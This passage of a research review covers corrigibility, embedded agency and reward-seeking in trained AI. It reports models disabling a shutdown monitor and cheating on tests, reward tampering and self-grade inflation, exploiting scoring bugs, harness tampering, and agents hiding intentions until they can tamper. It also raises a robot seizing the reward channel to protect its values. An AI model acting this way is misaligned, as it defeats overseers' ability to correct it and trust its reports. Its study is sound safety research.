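Nayebi's design gives an agent five ranked utility functions, which pass to every agent it creates. He also proved a negative result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward function. He considers worlds in which such an agent can shut itself down for a reward of 0, or take an action that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. Some catastrophic states also give a positive reward. He concludes that no single reward function can make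 the agent corrigible in all such worlds.

Nayebi's result doesn't refute the other designs, because it concerns an agent that counts the replaced rewards at face value, and an agent that scores the future by its present program doesn't do that. His own agent also adds its five functions, suitably weighted, into a single number at each step, so keeping the functions separate can't be why it avoids the problem. His positive theorems hold because the functions reward deference directly and the agent in his model cannot overwrite them.

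Hudson's construction, which scores each action as if the agent had refused correction, bears more directly on tampering. Because the score arrives before the action has any effect, the agent can't raise the score by changing its goal or the way its designers evaluate it. Hudson proves that this holds even if training has left the agent caring about the reward itself. He also proves that when an agent has enough different actions available, the only goals this robust are those that score just the present state and the chosen action, without counting the action's results or any later scores.

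Long-term consequences still affect the agent's choice, because each action's score is a forecast of how well it would serve the original goal. The design therefore doesn't fix a bad original goal. For the chess agent that could edit its referee program, editing was worth 9 and honest play 6. Hudson's construction adds the same small bonus to both scores for accepting correction, so the agent still edits the program, though it would now let its designers stop it.

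Hudson's test on three language models followed the same pattern. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the instructions set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent when the instructions set the transformed goal. They tried to cheat about 90 per cent of the time under either goal.

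Researchers disagree about how much corrigibility reduces performance. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", and that the evidence for catastrophic resistance to shutdown is too weak to justify that tax. Hudson proves that his construction does not reduce performance on the original goal until somebody requests a correction. The proof assumes that the agent can forecast exactly what would happen if it refused the correction. A trained agent would have to estimate this, even though its training teaches it to accept corrections.

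## Do the results hold for an agent computed inside its own world?

Most of the theorems so far assume that an agent acts on the world but that the world can't disturb its calculations. A real program runs inside the world, so the world can disturb its calculations too. Demski and Garrabrant divide the open questions about such embedded agents into four problems: how they should make decisions, how they can model a world larger than themselves, how they can trust a successor, and how to keep their parts from working against each other. Some of the earlier results still hold for embedded agents, but others require the agent's calculations to be separate from the world.

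### What AIXI cannot represent

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are programs that take its actions as input and return percepts. With two steps to go and no discounting, AIXI values its position as

max over a₁ of Σ P(e₁ | a₁) · [r₁ + max over a₂ of Σ P(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · r₂],

where each sum runs over the possible percepts. The probabilities P come from the hypotheses. The two maxima belong to AIXI's own rule, and they express the assumption that AIXI will choose the best action at each step. Experience can change any of the probabilities, but it can't replace the second maximum with "whatever a damaged computer would output".

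AIXI can still expect some kinds of harm. One hypothesis might be that percepts stop when an anvil lands on a certain machine, which counts as zero reward from then on. Another might be that the world ignores AIXI's actions after the impact. But AIXI can't expect to go on receiving percepts while choosing badly, so it has no reason to protect its program as such, unlike the survival agent, and no reason to want a better one. In effect, it plans like the ignorant agent, which assumes it will keep its present policy.

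Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, uses an example from Samuel Alexander in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation flips bits in its computer. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.7 per step for working in a clean room. In a radioactive room, it receives 1 for lifting a barrel and 0 for dropping it, but the radiation makes it drop half the barrels it chooses to lift. After a hundred visits, the robot's record shows a reward of 1 for every lift and 0 for every drop. AIXI concludes that it should go back and lift, expecting 1 per step. It gets 0.5 on average, and further visits don't correct the mistake, because AIXI treats each dropped barrel as a bad move that it won't repeat.

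### Could experience teach it?

Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed games to expose this blindness. In one, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and meets Omega, which carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if it sees that the first eight registers of Rob's computer contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo on the next turn. If Rob runs AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, it never gets the $100, however long it trains, because AIXItl chooses only what goes into the output register, while Omega also inspects the registers that hold the program.

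One reply was to run AIXItl on a virtual machine. AIXItl would output a complete program, which Rob would run to the end before reloading AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then write the program that Omega wants to see. But it wouldn't know that the backup existed, so it would have no reason to protect it. Soares objected to connecting AIXItl's output to its code because the result is no longer AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl don't cover it.

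Another of Soares's games has a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or crack the box with a very long computation and take all ten, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent heats up. Soares argued that AIXI could never connect its own computation with the heat. Wyeth considers this a poor example, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs will learn their usual effects, as it would for any other action. He suggests a harder version in which the heat makes the agent's own hardware choose wrongly. AIXI would not learn to expect that, because it plans its future actions and never predicts them.

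Defenders of AIXI also note that its hypotheses include simulated worlds containing a robot that behaves much like AIXI. With a camera and a mirror, AIXI could gather evidence for such a world and learn what happens to robots when anvils fall on them. Critics reply that AIXI would still regard the robot's computer as something whose activity matches its decisions without producing them, so it wouldn't pay even a penny to shield the computer's memory from a cosmic ray.

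Hutter has long argued that AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on its own head, since people who believed in an immaterial soul stayed alive. But those people also felt pain, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Designers could give AIXI a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever its body is in danger. It could then learn to avoid danger before it understood what the signal meant.

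Much of the disagreement between Hutter and Wyeth turned out to depend on whether AIXI's record after a fault contains the action AIXI chose or the action the robot carried out. In the radioactive room, if the record contains the chosen action, the same hundred visits show that choosing to lift is rewarded only half the time. AIXI then values the room at 0.5 and stays in the clean one.

Wyeth calls this version "hardened AIXI". At every step, it recalculates what it would have chosen in the past and treats any difference from the actions actually taken as a feature of the environment. If the pattern of faults is computable, hardened AIXI handles them as well as AIXI would handle an environment with the same faults built in. So a suitably defined AIXI can learn from experience to avoid damage, even though it never comes to believe that a computer produces its choices. It is less clear what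 it would learn about improvements. A real machine, which can only approximate AIXI, might treat its past miscalculations as faults and seek more computing power to reduce them, but this is a conjecture.

### Moving the agent into the world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment entirely, in two steps.

Orseau and Ring first extended their earlier model, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program, by letting the environment rewrite the agent's memory too. The agent no longer needs a separate channel for observations, because the environment can write them directly into the program that runs next. This space-embedded agent can predict that people will install better code or new sensors, which AIXI can't do even in principle. But an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the agent's code.

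In the second step, Orseau and Ring removed that computer, so that the environment itself computes the agent. Let π₁ be the program that the designers write, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be the later states of the part of the world where they put it. The value of a sequence of states is

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states π_t. The world's own laws, as far as anybody knows them, give the probability ρ of each next state. The utility function u scores the states so far, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value V(π₁) among all programs of at most l bits, where l is the length of program the designers are willing to write.

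AIXI's formula contains a maximum at every step, but Orseau and Ring's contains only one, over the initial program. After that, the world runs with no further maximization. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers who write the initial program make a real choice, and add that these programmers are also part of the environment.

The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because the agent's computation takes time in the world. One example uses a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square block of cells. One pattern inside the block is its "heart", and the utility is 1 at every step when the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, and this survival agent has to do its computing in cells that gliders can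 also hit.

Suppose a glider will hit the heart at step 6 of 20 unless the agent moves. One program computes a perfect escape but takes eight steps, so it scores 5. Another applies a crude rule in two steps and escapes 70 per cent of the time, so it scores 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 15.5 on average. If an outside computer did the computation instantly, the first program would score 20 and rank first.

The heart may move away from its original cells, and the line between the agent and its surroundings may become unclear or disappear soon after the start. The symbol π_t then stands only for the part of the world that the utility function takes as input. This can be the entire grid, for example if the designers choose a utility function that counts all the live cells.

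Because the agent's code is part of the world, the world can also respond differently to two agents that behave identically. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward maximiser can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. If the environment bases rewards on the agent's initial program, the agent can't improve its reward by modifying itself later. The theorem that realistic agents don't modify themselves for the worse doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the world responds only to an agent's actions.

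### No input is the reward channel by nature

In the ordinary model, each percept includes a number that the theory designates as the reward. Orseau and Ring's final formula uses a function to score states of the world and has no percepts. It therefore has a reward channel only if the designers choose a part of the world to serve as one and write a utility function that depends on it.

Suppose the utility function depends on the memory cell where a referee circuit records the chess agent's wins. As with the editable referee program, the agent can score more by rewiring the circuit than by playing honestly. The formula ranks a program that does so higher, because it doesn't distinguish forged score from earned score. We can call this wireheading only if we add that the designers meant the cell to report wins.

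The basic argument about tampering therefore still holds without the boundary. If the utility function reads a register and some program can fill that register, the best program is one that does. The designers can avoid this by scoring the chessboard instead, but then they have to specify which cells are the board, and an agent that rearranges its surroundings may move or copy the board. The example of John Smith and his medical file showed the same difficulty in Hibbard's proposal to score a model of the world.

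The argument that agents protect their goals changes more. Omohundro imagined an agent that protects a stored utility function. In Orseau and Ring's model, the utility function defines which program is best but need not appear inside that program. A program might score well because its behavior suits its world, without containing a goal that it could protect or anyone could edit.

The agent's memory is as vulnerable to tampering as its reward. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could falsify a reward maximiser's memory infinitely often without detection, but could do this only finitely often to a knowledge-seeking agent. They also prove that when the environment can edit memory, an agent that acts at random can do arbitrarily better than any deterministic agent.

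Orseau and Ring believe that their formula captures exactly what people trying to build general AI are looking for. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt seems justified for prediction, because the formula can rank programs only after somebody supplies the laws of the world, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about those laws. The formula also doesn't explain how the winning program would reason about changing itself.

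### The machine that waits for a proof

The best-known proposal for such reasoning is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that it will gain. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the machine's initial software as having two parts, a problem solver that does the ordinary work and a proof searcher. The proof searcher writes a replacement program and looks for a proof of the target theorem, which states that switching to that program now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Once the machine has checked a proof, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

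Each change is "globally optimal" because it has to be worth more than searching further. Suppose the present program is worth 6 and the searcher has found a patch worth 6.5. If the searcher has an even chance of finding a patch worth 8 by searching a little longer, and would otherwise keep the present program, searching further is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. The target theorem is then false for the patch worth 6.5, so the machine keeps searching.

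This optimality is relative to what the machine can prove. Schmidhuber pointed out, in a passage that *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes, that even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Orseau and Ring add that it can't predict changes that outsiders make to its code, although designers could let outsiders submit new code with a proof.

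### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A machine of this kind has trouble proving the benefit of even modest changes. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof using a fixed set of axioms, T. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

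The designers can easily justify this agent. It takes either the default action or one that T proves to be at least as good. They believe that whatever T proves is true, so they conclude that the agent never does worse than the default.

Now suppose the proposed action would install a new version of the agent that works in the same way, uses the same axioms and has an equally good default. The agent needs a proof, using T, that the new version will do at least as well as its default. It would like to repeat its designers' argument:

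1. The new version will either take its default action or take one that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the new version will do at least as well as its default.

The agent can prove step 1 by inspecting the new version's code. Step 2 is the problem, because T would have to prove it about itself. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, step 2 becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 doesn't equal 1, this means that T never proves a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent set of axioms of this strength can prove its own consistency.

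Löb's theorem generalizes this point. If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T already proves X. An agent whose axioms included step 2 for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that its default is the worst possible policy. Without step 2, the agent can't approve the new version, even if it differs only by a harmless sensor improvement.

An agent that trusts its successors anyway may never achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this "procrastination paradox" with an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent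 that uses ordinary axioms and can't trust its successor presses the button at once, so the obstacle also prevents this mistake.

One partial solution gives the agent a stack of axiom systems, T₀ to T₇, in which each system can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. A better solution uses an infinite sequence in which each system can prove that the next one is trustworthy, so the agent never runs out. This works only for claims that something holds at every time, where a program could check each time separately, such as "for every time t, the agent has not destroyed the world by time t". It doesn't cover claims such as "somebody will press the button eventually".

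The obstacle applies to the Gödel machine too, because the machine can't prove the consistency of a replacement that uses the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares also noticed that the machine can't prove that any switch is strictly better than carrying on, which it has to do before switching. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, and if they are, carrying on might lead it to "prove" and adopt the best possible policy by accident.

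Their model leaves out a great deal. They acknowledge that real agents seldom rely on formal proofs about the physical world, but they found almost the same procrastination paradox in a system that used probabilities instead. The theorem about realistic agents avoided the difficulty by assuming that an agent knows what each change to its policy would do. An embedded agent has to work that out by reasoning about a successor that may be as good at reasoning as it is, and in their model it can't complete the proof.

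### Checking changes by test

A designer could instead let an automatic checker, such as a set of tests, accept or reject each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checker that always gives an answer can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the checker on itself. The program performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong in both cases. A checker that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either.

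A checker can still be safe if it is allowed to reject good changes, and one that rejects every change never accepts a harmful one. Both guarantees hold again if the checker considers a limited number of candidates and judges them only by their performance in a test of fixed length. But they then apply only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. Suppose a chess program plays 100 rounds and the test covers only the first ten. It starts with 4 wins in the test and 50 afterwards. Each update gains one win in the test and loses two later. After five updates, the program has 9 wins in the test and 40 afterwards, so its total has fallen from 54 to 49 even though every update passed the check.

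In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence of improvement and limit the total risk of error across all changes. A designer who tolerates a 5 per cent risk overall might allow 2.5 per cent for the first change, 1.25 per cent for the next, and so on. This avoids Löb's theorem because the machine relies on its successor's measured performance, not its reasoning. The problem in the chess example remains if the measurements leave out what matters.

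### Agents that predict their own actions

Other work extends AIXI's method of learning to the agent's own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts, while joint AIXI has a single set of hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. When joint AIXI acts, the hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, so its own behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

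No program can compute joint AIXI's actions, so the true sequence may not match any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can ruin its predictions even in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed positive amount.

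They also proved a more encouraging result. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce another symbol. If the designers rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 at every step (with two possible symbols, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25), the agent eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes.

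The failure theorem assumes that somebody chooses the worst possible actions, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would choose them itself. The learning theorem doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Both theorems are about predicting percepts, so neither establishes that the agent would correctly foresee damage to its program or the effect of rewriting it.

Reflective oracles address the underlying mismatch. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether it will probably output 1 and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

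With such an oracle, an agent can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents as capable as itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. Reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses the oracle, can therefore represent a second reflective AIXI, which ordinary AIXI can't do. They also show that a program can approximate the oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although the program can't determine when this has happened. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but say it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement, because it already has unlimited computing power.

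Self-AIXI predicts its own policy separately from its environment. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed it, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, to save the effort of planning. It learns from its past actions what it tends to do, assumes it will continue that way, and picks the action that looks best on that assumption. They prove that its performance approaches AIXI's if its own policy is among those it considers possible and its estimates are reasonable for actions it doesn't usually take. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a case that meets the condition about its policy. Wyeth objects that the condition about unusual actions more or less assumes the conclusion.

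In his example, an agent on an island can stay there or jump into the water to reach another island. Once in the water, it can swim or let itself drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it expects 1. An agent that predicts its later actions jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to swimming. If it has never been in the water, it may never find out that it would swim.

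Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI tries to do, and optimises only its current action. In the radioactive room, it would learn from its record that it drops half the barrels there, so it would value the room at 0.5 and stay out without special hardening. However, this self-prediction can also keep it out of the water.

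| Agent | Radioactive room | Crossing the water |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, which plans its later actions | Goes in, expects 1 and gets 0.5 | Jumps and swims |
| Self-reflective AIXI, which predicts them | Stays out and gets 0.7 | Jumps only if it expects to swim |

Wyeth hoped to prove that self-reflective AIXI performs almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The proposal is the clearest account here of how an agent could learn that its surroundings affect its choices, but there is no general guarantee that the agent will choose well.

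### When a choice is evidence about a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, applies self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Each agent considers whole universes, which are programs that produce both its actions and its percepts. Simpler universes get more weight, as in AIXI. One piece of code can describe two similar agents, so a universe containing them has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it.

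This affects how the agent treats a copy of itself. Suppose two copies each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. A conventional agent defects, because defecting gets it more whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it believes the copy will match its choice with probability m, cooperating has an expected value of 0.6m and defecting has an expected value of 0.2m + (1 − m). It therefore cooperates when m is above about 0.71.

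Orseau's copies could never meet, which left open how copies would behave when their interests conflict. Meulemans and colleagues partly answer this by showing that copies that expect to act alike can cooperate even when each wants only its own reward. They also construct an alternative to the reflective oracle that lets agents predict each other consistently. A universe in this framework includes the way an agent learns, so the agent can expect its own behaviour to change. But the framework's main results concern prediction and cooperation, and don't settle which changes an agent would choose to make to its own program.

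### An agent smaller than its world

Except for AIXItl, the variants of AIXI described here have unlimited computing power, or an oracle in place of it, so they would gain nothing from a faster program. This removes the most ordinary reason for self-modification, which is to get more done with limited time and memory. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with such limits, and notes that AIXI would have no use for a calculator or a notepad.

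Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent is smaller than its world and can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. When it considers a patch, it has to estimate the results of computations it has no time to finish. Some researchers try to assign probabilities to those results. According to Wyeth, the best of these proposals can outdo every method that runs in polynomial time, but they take exponential time themselves, so an agent that wants a patch because it is short of time couldn't use them to evaluate the patch.

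## Does a system trained by reward want reward?

The reward maximisers in the theorems pursue reward by definition, but language models are not defined that way. During reinforcement learning, a training program scores the model's outputs and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model may never receive the score as an input, and in ordinary use there may be no score. Whether the model aims at reward therefore depends on how training has shaped it, and researchers disagree about that.

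### Reward as reinforcement

Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led up to it, which need not have been about reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the button strengthens those computations.

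The arithmetic of policy-gradient training, the kind of method the essay covers, supports part of this. The average push that training gives to an option is proportional to

p × (r − r̄),

where p is the probability that the agent now chooses the option, r is the option's reward and r̄ is the agent's average reward. Suppose cleaning pays 0.6 and pressing the button itself would pay the robot 1. If the robot never presses it, p is 0 and so is the push, however large the reward. If it presses on one step in a hundred, its average reward is 0.604 and the push is 0.01 × 0.396, or about 0.004. If it presses on half its steps, the push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

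So the robot forms the habit only after it has pressed the button, and slowly at first. AIμ would press at once, because it evaluates plans it has never tried. Turner accepts that if a robot hit the button by chance early in training, it would become more likely to hit it again. He advises trainers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing would do to it.

In the formal models, reward only adds to a score, but in training it changes the policy, so a system that takes the reward modifies itself. A robot that cares about clean floors could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the floors dirty. Turner expects it to refuse to press it for that reason, which is how a realistic agent judges a change to its goals. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarked that the robot might still want control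 of the button to stop anybody from changing its values, in which case it would seize the reward channel despite having no interest in reward.

Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce animals that aim at it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case in which an agent got reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and learned to run to the right.

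The coin example shows that training can produce a goal other than reward. It doesn't show that training will do so, because a system might learn to pursue anything that always accompanies reward, including reward itself.

### Why a trained system might aim at reward anyway

The writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum. Some of these algorithms search through possible futures for the highest predicted reward, so they can pursue a large reward they have never received. Turner agrees that AIXI would pursue reward, and suspects that whether a system does so depends on how much of its computation consists of searching as it acts. Part of this dispute is about words, since an algorithm can adjust a policy to increase reward while the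 policy itself aims at something else.

A more damaging reply is that language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, including descriptions of AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had reasoned that a system early in training has not yet learned about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In a follow-up, he withdrew that argument and said he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also suggested that a model might learn the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward and then behave accordingly.

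Training on many kinds of task may also push a model towards seeking reward. Suppose a model practises a hundred kinds of task, with a hundred attempts at each. Training then has 100 chances to strengthen a habit that helps only with sonnets, but 10,000 chances to strengthen the habit of working out how an answer will be marked. Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022, and added that such training also selects for actually doing the tasks.

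Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about locating the source of reward becomes relevant once a model has the concept of reward and some skill at finding out what earns it, but only if the model wants reward.

### What each side predicts

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach a reward button without anybody stopping it. The competing accounts predict different behaviour:

| Situation | If it wants reward | If it wants clean floors | If it has only a habit of pressing |
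|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar button would give it reward | Presses it | Leaves it alone, or guards it | Ignores it |
| The familiar button stops giving reward, and the robot knows | Stops pressing | Goes on cleaning | Keeps pressing |
| It can have reward without cleaning, or cleaning without reward | Takes the reward | Cleans | Does whatever training strengthened in similar situations |

The first two columns are harder to tell apart if people are watching. A robot that wants reward may keep cleaning until it can tamper safely, just as Bengio and colleagues expect their agent to hide its intentions.

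Turner has written that he would be proved wrong by a published result describing a system that chooses to get more reward without doing its task, rather than do the task for less reward, in over 70 per cent of cases across varied tasks. The system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and its preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward. Turner predicts that nobody will produce such a system by accident.

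The last condition excludes specification gaming, Turner's term for reward hacking that does not tamper with the measurement. For example, a model might write the expected answers into its program so that the program passes its tests. Turner classes nearly all the cheating seen in language models as specification gaming.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model controls its reward directly. Their initial lemma assumes that an action yielding the maximum observed reward of 1 is always available, and that no honest action yields more than r_task < 1 on average. Tampering then gives an expected return at least 1 − r_task higher than acting honestly, whatever the discount factor, because the agent can tamper at every later step after either choice and the two options differ only in the present step. With r_task = 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8.

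The lemma identifies the best policy for a reward maximiser. To see whether training would lead to it, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and received its true score as reward.
- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
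- In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade was the reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The summaries' score was ROUGE, an automatic measure of their overlap with a reference text. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and true score were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition, where the grade was the reward, and about 0.55 in the honest condition, where it wasn't. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that would have occurred without an incentive. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20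 in the selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the honest condition.

This is good evidence that control of the reward causes inflation, because the two self-grading conditions differed only in whether the grade counted, but it is much weaker evidence of a motive. Africa and Ting used a policy-gradient method that compares each reward with a running average. If the average is 0.8, a grade of 1 makes the model more likely to give that grade again, with the update weighted by 0.2, and a grade of 0.5 makes it less likely to repeat that grade, with the update weighted by 0.3. Over 500 rounds, this produces high grades whether or not the model represents a grade as a reward.

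Mistral got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right in the selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned no reward in that condition. It seems more likely that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and that training didn't destroy the skill.

To test whether the trained models want reward or are acting from habit, researchers could tell them that an outside examiner now sets the reward. A model that wanted reward and believed the message should stop inflating grades and try to answer well, while a model acting from habit should keep writing high grades. Africa and Ting didn't run this test. Their honest condition can't replace it, because those models never had the chance to learn that high grades bring reward.

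### Tampering outside the self-grading test

An earlier experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), gave a model a more explicit opportunity. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude by stages towards editing its own reward function. According to Turner, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which he counts in favour of his view. The result suggests that tampering wasn't a strong general aim of that model. But it is more than two years old, and the low rate could mean either that the model didn't want reward or that it rarely thought of this way to get it.

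Later work found that an open reward channel can do damage even when the agent seldom uses it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested small learning agents that generated an extra reward internally to help them learn. Some had an action that reset this reward. Only 4 of 20 agents with that action solved the task, compared with all 20 agents without it. A measure of success during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136 when the action was available. Agents trained only on the task's own reward scored 0.286, although that comparison is rough because the two groups used different random seeds.

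Yet near the end of training, the agents with the reset action used it on only 7.9 per cent of steps, whereas choosing at random among their seven actions would have given 14.3 per cent. The rate had risen above chance early in training before it fell. Their behaviour was also much more varied, equivalent to an even choice among four or five actions, compared with one or two for the agents that couldn't reset the signal. This doesn't look like the behaviour of agents devoted to their reward. Resetting apparently spoiled the signal they needed for learning.

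More capable models cheat deliberately, in the sense that they can describe what they are doing. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code and subverting the set-up of tasks. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies and showed they knew users wouldn't want them. This rules out simple misunderstanding, but a model may exploit a scoring bug either because it wants a high score or because training strengthened a general readiness to take shortcuts.

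*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their harness, the code around a model that gives it tools and runs its tasks. Later versions inherit the edited code. If one version corrupts the measure of success, its successors may judge their own changes by that corrupted measure, and the errors can compound.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, sometimes including reasoning about the process that will score them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied such reasoning, which they call metagaming, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It increased during a capabilities-focused stage of training OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. According to a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower on the toy test than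 two other versions from training. One reader tentatively suggested that safety training had reduced the tendency, or at least hidden it.

A model's reasoning about tests is hard to interpret. The account on OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. Someone who saw only its actions would think it was indifferent to the test. By the end of the capabilities training, the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated.

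A model's writing "To get higher reward, I should do X" doesn't show what motivates it either. Turner says the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way AIs talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or valuing reward for itself. In his 2022 essay, he denied only that valuing reward for itself would become a trained system's main motive.

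Højmark and colleagues propose to measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs and comparing the results. They define a reward-seeker as a model that targets its grader's judgements directly instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Suppose one copy of a model comes to believe that its grader gives higher scores to short answers, and another that the grader gives higher scores to long ones. If their answers then differ in length, the belief about the grader is influencing behaviour, whatever the written reasoning contains. Each copy might still be treating the grader's scoring as evidence of what users want. The test could rule this out by also telling both copies that users prefer answers of medium length.

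### What OpenAI's agents were after

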